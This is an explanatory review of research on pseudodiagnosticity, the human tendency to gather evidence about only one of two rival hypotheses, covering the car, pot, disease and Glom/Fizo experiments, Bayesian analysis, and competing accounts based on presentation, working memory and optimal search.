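# Why people check evidence against only one hypothesis: explanations of pseudodiagnosticity

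## The task and the behaviour to be explained

Pseudodiagnosticity is the habit of collecting several figures about one of two rival hypotheses, without asking how well the other would explain the same facts, and then drawing a conclusion as if the figures had distinguished between the two. The psychologist Michael Doherty and three colleagues named the habit in 1979. Researchers have since offered several explanations of it, and some deny that the experiments show an error.

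Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan (1993) show the habit in a simple form with a problem about a car. *A Rarity Heuristic for Hypothesis Testing* (Feeney, Evans and Venn, 2000) reprints the wording. Your sister owns a car that is either an X or a Y. You have forgotten which, but you remember that it gets more than 25 miles to the gallon and that nothing major has gone wrong with it in the two years since she bought it. You then learn that 65% of Xs get more than 25 miles to the gallon. You may see only one of three other figures before you decide which car she owns.

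The four figures fit into a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each feature of the car:

| | Car X | Car Y |
|---|---|---|
| Over 25 miles per gallon | 65% (the anchor) | the row choice |
| No major mechanical trouble in two years | the column choice | the diagonal choice |

H is the hypothesis that the car is an X, and not-H is the rival hypothesis that it is a Y. Exactly one of them is true. A datum, D, is an observed feature that bears on the choice between them. Each cell of the table holds a likelihood, written P(D|H), which is the probability of the datum if the hypothesis is true. The anchor is the one likelihood that participants get at the start. The hypothesis it concerns is usually the focal hypothesis, the one the reasoner is attending to.

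The row choice is the same datum under the other hypothesis (how many Ys are economical?). The column choice is the other datum under the same hypothesis (how many Xs are reliable?). The diagonal choice is the other datum under the other hypothesis. Most people make the column choice. In the original experiment, 59% did so, while 28% made the row choice.

### Why the row figure looked like the only right answer

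It is easy to misread a likelihood. If 65% of Xs are economical, it does not follow that an economical car has a 65% chance of being an X, because that chance also depends on how many Ys are economical. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the dependence explicit. In its odds form it reads:

P(H|D) / P(not-H|D) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(D|H) / P(D|not-H)]

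The left side is the odds on H after the datum is known. The first term on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds before the datum is known. The last term is the likelihood ratio, and the datum affects the odds only through this ratio. A ratio above 1 moves the odds towards H, a ratio below 1 moves them towards not-H, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the greater the diagnosticity of the datum.

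Suppose that X and Y were equally likely, so that the prior odds are 1. The anchor supplies the numerator of the likelihood ratio, and the row choice supplies the denominator. Feeney and colleagues consider two possible values for the denominator. If only 25% of Ys do over 25 miles per gallon, the ratio is 65/25, or 2.6, and the probability that the car is an X rises from 50% to 72%. If 90% of Ys do, the ratio is 65/90, or about 0.72, and the probability of X falls to 42%, so Y becomes more likely. The anchor alone therefore cannot show whether the car is more likely to be an X or a Y.

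The column choice might reveal that 80% of Xs go two years without major trouble. Both figures seem to favour X, but the reasoner now knows only the top half of each ratio. If the matching figures for Y were 25% and 40%, the two features together would favour X by 5.2 to 1 (assuming that economy and reliability are unrelated within each model). If the figures for Y were 90% and 95%, the same features would favour Y by about 1.6 to 1. The diagonal choice is no better on this analysis, since it gives the top of one ratio and the bottom of the other. Participants who make it tend to say they wanted some information about each datum and each hypothesis.

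In *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996) argue that when someone knows one likelihood and can learn only one more, only the other figure in the same row permits a proper calculation. They consider the remaining two figures pseudodiagnostic because people treat them as if they distinguished between the hypotheses, although neither completes a likelihood ratio.

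The arithmetic is indisputable, but it does not by itself show that a figure is worthless if it completes no ratio. Critics of the standard analysis later challenged that further claim.

### Pots, islands and invented diseases

The founding experiment (Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo, 1979) had an archaeological theme and no anchor. According to *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues, 1981), participants received two data and two hypotheses, then uncovered any two of the four likelihoods. Only two of the six possible pairs complete a likelihood ratio. The overwhelming majority of participants picked one of the other four pairs and drew a conclusion from it.

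The 1981 experiment used a booklet modelled on the earlier one. In it, an undersea explorer has found a valuable pot and wants to return it to its homeland, which must be either Coral Island or Shell Island. The pot has a wide mouth and a curved handle. Each island has a museum with records of about 1,000 pots, which makes the prior odds equal. The explorer can telephone the museums to ask what percentage of their pots have a given feature, but the supervisors are busy and answer only one question per call. Participants made two calls, each by peeling an opaque sticker off a printed table, and then named an island.

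On the first pot, 38 of the 167 students (23%) uncovered a complete row. Peeling at random would have produced about 33%, so something other than chance made these students less likely to complete a row. Missing the row also made them less accurate. Of the 38 who had a row, 37 named the right island, compared with only 46 of the other 129.

The experimenters chose percentages that would mislead students who looked only at Coral Island. The stickers for that island hid figures of 61% for wide mouths and 52% for curved handles. Both are more than half, so a student who chose to see only these two figures would naturally conclude that the pot came from there. But the figures for Shell Island were 66% and 58%, so each feature pointed weakly to Shell. With other percentages, the same habit could have looked harmless. The experiment establishes that people choose this way and that the choice can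 mislead them, but not how often it misleads anyone outside the laboratory. Doherty and colleagues concede in their 1996 paper that finding this out would take a survey of real environments.

Kern and Doherty (1982) gave the problem to people with professional training in diagnosis, 65 advanced medical students who had finished all their academic work for the MD and were serving clinical clerkships in a university hospital system. The students imagined a patient on an island with a high fever and a rash. Two diseases, Type A and Type B, were about equally common among the islanders. Both were fictitious, so the students could not fill in missing figures from memory. This time they were given one likelihood as an anchor, a .84 probability of a rash given Type A disease. Stickers hid the other three likelihoods, and each student peeled off one sticker and wrote down a diagnosis.

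Every student did two such problems, and only 11 of the 65 chose the row figure on both. Someone picking at random among three stickers would choose the row both times one time in nine, or about seven people in 65, so the medical students did barely better than chance. Kern and Doherty concluded that the students "sought diagnostically irrelevant information when relevant information was equally available". We can't tell from the number who were right twice how the errors divided between column and diagonal, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only novices have this habit.

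### What an explanation has to account for

The most obvious behaviour to explain is the preference for the column. If people were simply confused, their choices would be spread evenly across the three figures. In one of the 1996 experiments, Doherty and colleagues gave 155 students a problem of the same form, and 69 chose the column, 45 the row and 41 the diagonal. This preference was weak by the standards of the literature. The instructions had stressed that the percentages in a row need not add up to 100. Someone who wrongly assumes that they must, so that 81% for one hypothesis implies 19% for the other, has no reason to choose the row, and some participants in earlier studies may well have assumed this. The column was still the most popular choice after the warning.

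The preference also changes with conditions, which can help distinguish rival explanations. Participants in the 1981 experiment worked through four pots and learned after each whether they had named the right island. One group also had to peel a third sticker each time, which guaranteed that they saw one complete row. By the fourth pot, 71% of that group chose rows unprompted, against 33% of the group that got only feedback. Being right by luck taught people to keep choosing worthless figures. In the feedback-only group, all 41 students who had used such figures and still named the correct island on the third pot chose worthless figures again on the fourth.

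Choices also change without training. Many people choose the row when the anchor is low or concerns an uncommon feature. *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012) adds that people may look at both sides more readily when choosing between two actions than when working out which of two things is true. General ignorance of Bayes's theorem cannot explain these differences, because it would be the same in every condition.

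Everyone in the feedback-only group who picked worthless figures for the fourth pot still named an island, but this is weak evidence of confidence because the booklet offered no way to abstain. The last three pages provide better evidence, because there the students judged the strategies of three other divers and could answer "can't tell". Only 28 of the 167 students understood the principle by the experimenters' strict criteria, which included explaining that one needs the same feature from both islands.

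The 1996 experiment measured confidence on a scale from .50 (no idea) to 1.0 (certain). Among people who drew the correct inference, average confidence was .683 after a row choice, .685 after a column choice and .665 after a diagonal choice. Those who chose the row, which completed a likelihood ratio, were no more confident than those who did not. They were also more confident than their ratio warranted, because with equal prior odds the row figures in those problems justify a probability of only about .58.

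### Confirmation bias and the explanations that followed

Doherty and his co-authors originally interpreted the effect as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence in favour of what one already believes. In Feeney and colleagues' summary of this view, people think only about the focal hypothesis, the one they favour, and try to find support for it. In 1981, Doherty and colleagues compared the effect to the famous results of Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task of 1960. Wason's participants tried to discover the rule behind a sequence of three numbers by proposing sequences of their own. Someone who suspects "numbers increasing by two" might propose 8-10-12, hear that it fits, and not notice that it fits "increasing numbers" equally well. Doherty and colleagues described the habit they had found as "wholly dysfunctional and irrational".

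The confirmation-bias reading confuses a claim about attention with a claim about motive. A person can overlook Y without wanting the car to be an X. The task doesn't reward one answer over the other, and asking for the column figure is not a safe way to protect a favoured hypothesis, because it might turn out to be 10%. The 1979 paper had already suggested a different explanation, that people find it far easier to think about two data in relation to one hypothesis than about one datum in relation to two. This would be a limit on what the mind handles comfortably, and would not require a wish to be proved right.

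Later explanations mostly dropped the motive. Work by Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff in 1983, and by Doherty's group in 1996, suggests that whether people consult the rival hypothesis depends on how the experimenter asks the question and lays out the information. Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan proposed that people can hold only one hypothesis at a time in working memory, the small store of information a person can actively think with, and that they test the one they believe to be true. Feeney, Evans and Clibbens (1997), in *Probabilities, Utilities and Hypothesis Testing*, pointed instead to background beliefs. Someone who already knows that a feature is rare or common among cars in general has a rough idea of the missing figure before asking for it.

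All three assume that the standard analysis of the abstract task is correct. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009) reject it in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*. They accept Bayes's theorem but argue that psychologists misapplied it and that, correctly analysed, the usual choice is largely the one a reasoner who wants to pick the true hypothesis should make.

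## How the question is put and the information laid out

If people overlook the rival hypothesis only because nothing in the task draws attention to it, changing the wording or layout should make them consider it. Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff studied this in 1983 and found that presentation makes a large difference. Doherty's group later tried to find out how much help people need.

### The Bear's Club problem

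Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff used a problem with no stickers and no limit on what participants could ask for. As Crupi and colleagues describe it, the problem concerns a guest at a party where everyone is either a university professor or a business executive. The guest belongs to the Bear's Club. Participants judged whether each of four percentages was relevant to the guest's profession:

- the percentage of people at the party who are professors
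- the percentage of professors at the party who belong to the Bear's Club
- the percentage of executives at the party who belong to the Bear's Club
- the percentage of Bear's Club members who are at the party

Bayes's theorem requires all of these except the last. The share of professors gives the prior odds, and the membership rates of the two professions give the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 60% of the guests are professors and the rest are executives, and that 20% of the professors and 60% of the executives belong to the club. The prior odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of a professor and the likelihood ratio is one third, so the odds after the evidence are 1 to 2, and the guest is probably an executive. The number of club members who came to the party doesn't matter, because we already know that this one did.

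If H is the hypothesis that the guest is a professor, the membership rate among executives is P(D|not-H). The share of participants who called it relevant ranged from 34.5% to 78% across conditions. Crupi and colleagues report that two other items scored above 70% in every condition. One was the share of professors at the party. They describe the other as the share of club members at the party, but they probably meant the membership rate among professors, P(D|H), because they count it among the items that Bayes's theorem requires. If so, most participants saw that P(D|H) was relevant however the problem was presented, but their view of P(D|not-H) depended heavily on the presentation.

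McKenzie (1998), in *Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis*, cites the study as evidence that people consider the alternative more when a question mentions both hypotheses. Here, such a question would be "Is the guest a professor or an executive?" rather than "Is the guest a professor?" Making the alternative more specific had no effect. The range alone does not show how much each change contributed, but a fixed inability to understand the evidence cannot explain a spread of more than 40 percentage points.

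The study also matters for the argument that the usual choice in the car problem is no mistake. Someone allowed to see only one more figure might have a good reason to prefer the column. Participants in the Bear's Club problem could choose any number of figures as relevant, so they had no such reason to reject P(D|not-H). Crupi and colleagues, who defend the column choice, accept that people did not always follow Bayesian principles in this problem.

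Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff concluded that people generally have a qualitative understanding of diagnosticity if someone else selects and organises the information for them. They added that such organised presentations are "probably the exception rather than the rule in everyday experience". In a companion review, *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective* (1983), Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom argued that researchers had applied the label "confirmation bias" to several distinct phenomena, and that some supposed biases might not be biases. But they also described the neglect of P(D|not-H) as a "powerful metabias".

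### Choosing questions and choosing data

Social psychologists had meanwhile found that people can be rather good at choosing evidence. In an experiment by Skov and Sherman (1986), participants imagined visiting a planet inhabited by Gloms and Fizos. They had to identify an invisible creature and could choose two yes/no questions to ask it. A list showed 12 features and how common each was among both kinds of creature. McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, gives a version with eight features, including these four:

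| Feature | Gloms | Fizos | Expected likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear hula hoops | 10% | 50% | 2.76 |
| Have gills | 68% | 72% | 1.08 |
| Gurgle a lot | 90% | 50% | 2.76 |
| Exhale fire | 50% | 10% | 2.76 |

The last column measures the diagnosticity of a question, which differs from the diagnosticity of a datum. An ordinary likelihood ratio applies to a datum the reasoner already has. Someone choosing a question doesn't yet know whether the answer will be yes or no, and the two answers may differ in strength. Doherty and colleagues therefore define the expected likelihood ratio (ELR) as an average over both answers:

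ELR = P(D) × LR(D) + P(not-D) × LR(not-D)

Here D means that the creature has the feature, and LR is the likelihood ratio for each answer. Any ratio below 1 is first replaced by its reciprocal, so that evidence for a Fizo counts as much as equally strong evidence for a Glom.

If Gloms and Fizos are equally common, the creature will answer yes to the question about hula hoops 30% of the time, halfway between 10% and 50%. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 10/50, which becomes 5 when inverted. A no has a ratio of 90/50, or 1.8. The expected ratio is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1.8, or 2.76. The question about gills scores 1.08, barely above 1, the score of a question whose answer can give no information.

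Skov and Sherman's participants strongly preferred the most diagnostic questions. They almost always chose a diagnostic question that might count against their hypothesis over a weak one that might support it. McKenzie explains two other preferences. People testing whether a creature is a Glom would rather ask about gurgling than hula hoops, because a Glom would probably answer yes. They also prefer gurgling to fire-breathing, because the percentage of Gloms that gurgle (90%) is more extreme than the percentage that breathe fire (50%). These preferences don't make the test less informative here, since all three questions are equally diagnostic.

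People can choose well in this task with little knowledge of Bayes's theorem. When the hypotheses are equally likely, the expected ratio is closely related to the difference between the two percentages, and McKenzie suggests that people may just look for a large difference. They are worse at interpreting the answers. With percentages like those for hula hoops, a yes should reduce the probability of a Glom from 50% to 17%, and a no should raise it to 64%, but participants in a study by Slowiaczek and colleagues (1992) estimated 27% and 62%.

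The question task also makes the pseudodiagnostic error impossible. Both percentages for each feature are on the page, so anyone who picks a feature gets a complete likelihood ratio, and nobody can make a column choice. In a data task, such as Kern and Doherty's problem about fever and rash, participants know which features are present and must look for the percentages. To choose the row, they have to realise unprompted that the hidden figure for the rival hypothesis might be as high as the one they can see.

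The two kinds of experiment differed in many other ways, including their stories and participants. Chadwick and Doherty (1993) removed most of those differences by randomly assigning people to a question task or a data task, both about Gloms and Fizos. People chose diagnostically in the question task and pseudodiagnostically in the data task, so incidental differences are unlikely to explain the conflict between the two literatures. Doherty and colleagues report only the direction of this result, with no figures.

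Clearly stating an alternative hypothesis is not always enough to make people compare the two. Every data task with two named hypotheses states the alternative clearly. The students with the pot knew that it came from either Coral Island or Shell Island, and most still failed to compare the islands on the same feature. This casts doubt on a popular generalisation in social psychology. A textbook by Sabini (1995) suggested that people test hypotheses in a relatively unbiased way if they have a clearly stated alternative in mind. Trope and Mackie (1987) had found some evidence for this when they asked people to make up their own questions about a category. People produced diagnostic questions only if the experimenters had specified an alternative.

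### How much structure people need

Some of the failure might come from the mistaken belief that the two figures in a row must sum to 100%. Doherty and colleagues call this "illicit complementation".

In the first of their five experiments, they tried to remove this belief by first showing participants a sample problem with all four percentages visible. The rows added up to 131% and 84%, and they included a note in bold italics that no row or column had to sum to 100%. The column was still the most popular choice, and only 29% chose the row. That was more than in most of the group's earlier studies, so the mistaken belief may have contributed to those results. But almost exactly the same share chose the row in the car problem, where more people chose the column and fewer chose the diagonal. The warning may have weakened some people's preference for the column without showing them why they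 needed the row.

The second experiment replaced percentages with verbal facts. In one problem, students had to decide whether a tree with reddish, oval leaves was a Canadian birch or an American birch. They learned that Canadian birches have oval leaves and could ask for one more fact. Across eight such problems, 96 students made 607 column choices, 123 row choices and 38 diagonal choices. In a problem about a disease, all 96 chose the column. Again, it made no difference whether the alternative was specific (an American birch) or vague ("some other kind of fish").

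Despite the lopsided numbers, this experiment is poor evidence of an error. If at least one of the two features distinguishes the trees, asking about the colour of Canadian birch leaves will always identify the tree. If the leaves are not reddish, the tree must be American. If they are reddish, Canadian birches match the tree on both features, so American birches must fail to match on one of them and the tree is Canadian. Asking about the shape of American birch leaves identifies the tree only if they are not oval. Doherty and colleagues acknowledge that asking about the same hypothesis is the best choice here. The experiment does show that people strongly prefer to keep asking about the same hypothesis, and that this preference can serve them well when facts are all-or-nothing.

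The other three experiments removed the need to test a hypothesis. Doherty and colleagues wondered whether people understood diagnosticity but were overloaded by having to consider that a hypothesis might be true or false. They therefore told 316 students that the creature they had met was a Glom, and asked them to choose the percentages that would best convince somebody else of this.

In Experiment 3, 189 students saw a table of ten percentages, two for each of five features. Both figures were visible for one feature, and only the Glom figure, 92%, for another. The students could peel three stickers, enough to complete two more likelihood ratios. Only 17% did so when the visible pair favoured a Glom (85% of Gloms against 35% of Fizos), and 13% when it favoured a Fizo. The share rose to 30% when the visible pair was 85% and 88%. Seeing that a high percentage for Gloms could go with an equally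 high one for Fizos evidently helped, but most students still didn't complete both ratios. A belief that the two figures must sum to 100% can't be the only reason, since the visible pair contradicted it.

If students had picked three of the seven stickers at random, about 23% would have completed no ratio (8 of the 35 possible selections) and about 9% would have completed two (3 of 35). The actual figures across the three conditions were higher, at 62% and 21%. A minority seem to have known what they needed, but the most common selection in every condition was three more figures about Gloms.

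Experiment 4 removed the numbers in case they had distracted people. Its 65 students ticked statements such as "The percentage of Gloms who eat iron ore", and 18 of them (28%) completed two ratios. The true figure may be lower, because the statements were ordered so that anyone who ticked the three below the given one would appear to have chosen correctly.

Experiment 5 gave the most help. All the percentages were visible, in pairs, and 62 students selected four to take back to a sceptical colleague:

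| Feature | Gloms | Fizos | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 35% | 2.43 |
| Second | 92% | 68% | 1.35 |
| Third | 41% | 7% | 5.86 |
| Fourth | 75% | 68% | 1.10 |

The best selection is both figures for the first feature and both for the third, which together favour a Glom by about 14 to 1 if the features are independent. Only 14 students chose two complete pairs of any kind, while 16 chose one pair and 32 chose none. The most popular selection, made by 18 students, was the 7% for Fizos together with 85%, 92% and 75% for Gloms. These are the most striking numbers on the page, but no two of them describe the same feature, so they can't be combined into a ratio. A colleague who hears that only 7% of Fizos have a feature cannot tell whether it is common among Gloms or even rarer.

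Of the 44 complete pairs that students selected, 39 were one of the two most diagnostic, and nobody picked the least diagnostic. This fits Skov and Sherman's results. But about half the students took only one figure from every pair they used, even though the pairs were already side by side, which shows that a helpful layout is not enough. Doherty and colleagues concluded that people choose diagnostically only when they both see the figures in pairs and have to select them that way.

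All three of these experiments are open to the objection that persuading someone is different from finding out the truth. A student might reasonably guess that a colleague would find 92% impressive whatever the figure for Fizos. Experiment 5 asked students to convince a sceptic, which makes this less plausible but doesn't rule it out. The results are therefore better evidence that people expect a single likelihood to persuade others than that they would be persuaded by it themselves.

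### Learning to make the comparison

People can learn to look for pairs, though being told that they are wrong is often not enough. In the 1981 experiment with the pots, Doherty and colleagues recorded what students did after they had relied on figures that completed no ratio. Adding up the results over the three later pots gives the following shares who then switched to a complete pair:

| Previous answer | Did not have to see a complete pair | Had to see a complete pair |
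|---|---|---|
| Correct by luck | 4 of 113 (4%) | 10 of 58 (17%) |
| Wrong | 17 of 77 (22%) | 35 of 65 (54%) |

These totals are only a rough guide because the same students are counted more than once. Seeing a pair and being wrong had the greatest effect together. But about a fifth of the students who were only told they were wrong also switched, so the group's 1996 paper overstates the result when it claims that students learned "if and only if" both happened.

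A mistake gave students a reason to doubt their method, and the extra sticker showed them what was wrong with it. Many still learned what to do without being able to explain it. By the end, 68 students reliably chose pairs and named the right island, but only 26 of them met the experimenters' criteria for understanding why.

Another approach is to change how people learn about the hypotheses. Klayman and Brown (1993) taught people about two illnesses either in parallel or separately. They expected parallel learners to associate each illness with the symptoms that distinguished it from the other, and separate learners to associate it with symptoms that were merely typical of it. McKenzie tested how these two ways of learning affect the search for evidence. The experiment used two invented illnesses, puneria and zymosis, and 16 symptoms, some common in only one illness, some in both and some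 in neither.

In an experiment by McKenzie, one group learned to tell patients with puneria from patients with zymosis, while the other learned to tell patients with each illness from patients without it. Everyone had to pass two tests without a mistake, and McKenzie then told both groups that every future patient would have exactly one of the illnesses. When they could ask a patient about eight symptoms, the 24 people who had learned the illnesses together preferred symptoms that distinguished them. The 25 who had learned them separately preferred symptoms common in the illness they were asked about, including symptoms equally common in the other illness.

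The separate learners had just shown that they knew which symptoms went with which illness, and most could correctly state that a patient had one illness or the other. Yet when told that a patient had a symptom common to both, 13 of the 25 usually said it raised their confidence in the illness in question, compared with 5 of the 24 who had learned by comparison. The separate learners also took longer to respond when they did allow for the other illness, which suggests that the comparison required an extra step.

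This was a question task, since participants chose symptoms to ask about, but they had to recall the likelihoods from memory. The separate learners did badly. People's success with Gloms and Fizos therefore seems to depend on having the two figures together, either in front of them or in memory, rather than on a special talent for choosing questions.

Covey and Lovie (1998) found that presentation also affects the order in which people look at information. Participants searched a table on a computer differently depending on whether the hypotheses were the columns or the rows, and on whether they had to evaluate one hypothesis or both. But participants could uncover every cell, and all of them eventually did. Crupi and colleagues point out that the study therefore cannot show which figure people would choose if they could have only one.

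### What presentation leaves unexplained

Presentation explains why two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about the same ability. It also explains why people who understand a comparison when they see one may never ask for it. It does not explain why people left to themselves arrange the evidence by hypothesis rather than by feature, or why their choices change when the layout stays the same and only the anchor changes.

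Part of the reason may be that experience is usually arranged by hypothesis. Doherty and colleagues quote the psychologist Robyn Dawes on professionals who say they can identify child abusers because they have worked with 50 or 500 of them. To learn which signs distinguish abusers, they would also need experience of people who seem to be abusers but are not, which their work rarely provides. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual likewise lists the symptoms of disorders without saying how often healthy people have them. Someone trained on such material is in much the same position as McKenzie's separate learners.

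These habits could carry over into the laboratory, but they do not fully account for Experiment 5, where the students had both figures in view and took only one. Doherty and colleagues drew on the psychologist Jonathan Evans's proposal that people decide what is relevant before they start reasoning about it. They suggested that people leave out information about the rival hypothesis at this first step. This describes the failure more precisely but does not explain why people would leave that information out. Their own explanation was that working memory is limited, and that two figures the task has already paired can count as a single item.

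## Holding one hypothesis in mind at a time

Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan had already proposed a memory limit in 1993, in the paper that introduced the car problem. Their account has three parts:

1. People test the hypothesis they currently believe to be true.
2. Working memory can operate on only one object at a time, such as one hypothesis.
3. People update their beliefs using information about that object.

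Someone who reads that 65% of Xs get more than 25 miles per gallon takes this as a sign that the car is an X. This hypothesis fills their working memory and leaves no room for Y, so they think only to ask whether Xs are also reliable, which is the column choice. If they learn that most Xs are reliable, they become more confident that the car is an X, because they don't consider how many Ys are reliable too.

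Mynatt and colleagues conceded that this explained the column choice only after the fact. But it also predicts that people will choose something else in certain cases, and the researchers tested two of them.

### When the anchor is low

If people test the hypothesis they believe, a low anchor should turn their attention to the other one. In a second experiment, Mynatt and colleagues changed the anchor from 65% to 35%, and the preference for the column reversed. They inferred that participants now thought the car was probably a Y and so wanted to know about Ys.

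It is less clear how many chose the row. Crupi and colleagues write in one place that a majority did, and in another that 57% chose either the row or the diagonal. Both statements can be true only if more than 50% chose the row and less than 7% chose the diagonal. Whether the 57% refers to the row alone or to the row and diagonal together, at most 43% still chose the column, down from 59%.

The row and diagonal figures are both about Ys, so someone thinking about Ys could ask how many are economical or how many are reliable. The memory account doesn't predict which question they would ask. If a large majority chose the row figure, that would suggest they also kept fuel economy in mind, which looks more like a comparison than a simple change of focus.

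### Buying a car instead of identifying one

Mynatt and colleagues also expected people to consider both cars when they had to decide what to do. In their action problem, you are buying a car and have narrowed the choice to X or Y. You care about petrol consumption and reliability, and the anchor and the three other figures are the same as before. This time 51% chose the row, compared with 28% in the inference problem about your sister's car.

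They reasoned that a car's fuel economy is only a clue when you want to know which car your sister owns, but is something you want when you are buying a car, or in their words "a direct representation of an end". Working memory still holds one object when you are buying, but that object can be fuel economy instead of one of the cars, so you naturally go on to ask how the other car compares.

The 51% is not evidence of better Bayesian reasoning, because a buyer has no observation to explain and so no likelihood ratio to complete. If the buyer scores each car by adding its two percentages and has no idea what the three missing ones are, all three are equally useful, because each could change the difference between the scores by the same amount. The row is the best choice only if economy matters more to the buyer than reliability.

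Girotto, Evans and Legrenzi argued in 1996 that the wording had produced the difference. Tsiourpas, Vallée-Tourangeau and Kordoutis (2010) describe Girotto and colleagues' experiment in *Determinants of diagnostic and pseudodiagnostic information selection*. The original inference problem opens with a particular car, while the original action problem opens with two features that concern the buyer. Girotto and colleagues swapped the emphasis, and people then chose the row more often in the inference problem than in the action problem. However, their new inference problem replaced the facts about the sister's car with facts about what concerned her, so it is unclear what the percentages were evidence for.

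Tsiourpas and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by removing the anchor and letting 200 students, 50 for each of four problems, choose two of the four figures. Random choice would produce a complete row about 17 times in 50. In each action problem, 33 of the 50 students chose one. In the inference problems, 22 did so when the list grouped the figures by car, and 14 when it grouped them by feature. Girotto and colleagues' objection cannot explain the whole difference, because one of the action problems used the wording they had written to focus attention on the car. Of the 66 complete rows in the action problems, 48 compared the cars on reliability, perhaps because choosing an unreliable car is an expensive mistake.

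Students showed no preference for the column in this experiment's two inference problems. In total, 36 chose a row, 33 chose a column (both figures for one car) and 31 chose a diagonal pair, almost exactly what chance would produce. This fits the memory account, because without an anchor there is no reason to believe in X rather than Y. It does not fit the experiment with the pots, where students also had no anchor but chose rows less often than chance.

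Acting may matter mainly because it makes people care about a feature. In *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning*, Villejoubert and Vallée-Tourangeau varied the relevance of the feature in the anchor and found that it determined whether people made the row choice or a supposedly worthless one. If that is why acting matters, an inference problem should also be able to elicit row choices if it makes the right feature seem important.

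### A limit or a habit

Jonathan Evans later proposed a more general version of the idea, the singularity principle. According to Murphy, Chen and Ross in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, the principle is that people consider one situation at a time unless something prompts them to think more widely, such as a hint or a failure to find an answer. This is weaker than Mynatt and colleagues' proposal because it implies that people can consider a second possibility but usually don't.

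Murphy and colleagues found support for the weaker claim in a different task. Participants saw coloured shapes that several children had supposedly drawn, and had to predict the colour of a new square. In one display, Federico had drawn seven squares and Cyrus four. Counting only Federico's squares favoured one colour, but counting Cyrus's as well made another more likely.

One group named the child who had most likely drawn the square and estimated the probability that this was right. Only 34% of their predictions took both children into account. Another group wrote down a probability for every child, and 69% of their predictions took both into account. Both groups gave the most likely child a probability of about 70%, so the first group knew that another child might have drawn it. Writing down every probability should not have helped if people could never use more than one possibility,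 although some participants may have relied on what they had written instead of holding it in memory.

People sometimes consider alternatives without such help. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010), in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, questioned 265 mental health practitioners. Some judged how likely a patient with a disorder was to have a certain symptom. Their average rating was 6.9 out of 10, and it fell only to 6.8 when they learned that no other cause of the symptom was present. Others judged how likely a patient with the symptom was to have the disorder. Their average rose from 5.9 to 6.7 when they learned that other causes were absent, so they had evidently allowed for those causes in their first answer. Two experiments with students gave the same pattern.

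These results count against the idea that people are generally limited to one hypothesis at a time, because working out a car's model from its features also means reasoning from effects to a cause. But Fernbach and colleagues asked people to judge a probability, not to choose evidence. A clinician may know that lethargy has many causes and still not think to ask how common it is among people who aren't depressed.

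Researchers could test the memory account by making people remember a string of digits while they choose a figure, or by comparing people with larger and smaller memory spans. No published study up to 2026 appears to have done either with the pseudodiagnosticity task. The digits would be a better test of the singularity principle than of the strict limit, because if people can't hold two hypotheses even without a distraction, adding one can't make them drop the second.

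The remaining evidence is indirect. Doherty and colleagues told students which hypothesis was true to reduce the burden on them, but this did not help. Anderson and Doherty (2023), in *Illusory Diagnosticity and Preference Hierarchy Under Numerically Opaque Stimulus Conditions*, found that people still tended to seek non-diagnostic information when they saw no percentages, so the preference does not require a high anchor. Individuals were also somewhat consistent in which kind of information they preferred. This consistency would be expected if the preference depended on memory span, but it could equally reflect training or habit.

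### The column as the better bet

Crupi and colleagues explain the reversal without assuming any limit on memory. They argue that someone who wants to name the right car should ask about Xs after a high anchor and about Ys after a low one.

They assume that the participant gains 1 for naming the true hypothesis and 0 for naming the false one. The value of a figure is therefore how much it is expected to raise the chance of being right. They also assume that each unseen figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and that learning one figure reveals nothing about the others. As in the standard analysis, they treat economy and reliability as independent within each model.

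On these assumptions, the anchor is informative by itself. An unseen figure is 50% on average, so the chance that an X has both features is .65 × .50, or .325, and the chance that a Y has both is .50 × .50, or .25. With equal prior odds, the probability that the car is an X is .325 / (.325 + .25), or about 57%. With a 35% anchor, the probability that it is a Y is about 59%. Participants who took 65% as a sign of X and 35% as a sign of Y were therefore right.

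The expected gains from one more figure are as follows:

| Anchor | Chance of being right without another figure | Gain from the column | Gain from the row or diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | .565 | .084 | .053 |
| 35% | .588 | .034 | .072 |

The reason is how much each answer could change the probabilities. With the 65% anchor, the column figure could put the chance of an X having both features anywhere from 0 to .65, against .25 for a Y. The row figure could put the chance for a Y anywhere from 0 to only .50, against .325 for an X. The column figure has the larger range, so there is more to learn from it. A column figure of 10% would raise the probability of Y to 79%, whereas a row figure of 90% would raise it only to 58%. With the 35% anchor, the range for X shrinks to between 0 and .35, and it becomes better to ask about Y. The best choice changes at an anchor of exactly 50%, where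 the two ranges are equal. The diagonal figure has the same range as the row figure, so the two are equally useful.

In *Pseudodiagnosticity misdiagnosed?*, Bond, Ormerod and Ball (2013) found a similar result by simulation. When the prior odds were even, the column led to the right hypothesis more often than the row, and the row did no better than the diagonal. They also ran an experiment with 150 people. In the problems with two hypotheses and two features, choices departed from an even split when the anchor concerned the hypothesis listed first, but not detectably when it concerned the one listed second. Neither a memory limit nor optimal search explains this effect of position.

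Other results also fit imperfectly. If the row and diagonal are worth the same, people should choose them about equally often. They nearly did in the 1996 experiment with the warning about percentages (45 to 41), but in the original car problem only 13% chose the diagonal, less than half the share that chose the row. Crupi and colleagues also discuss a 1988 study by Wolf, Gruppen and Billi, in which doctors early in their residency saw a case with a 58% anchor. Although the column was slightly better (a gain of .099 against .082), 58% of the doctors chose the row. The memory account explains this result no better.

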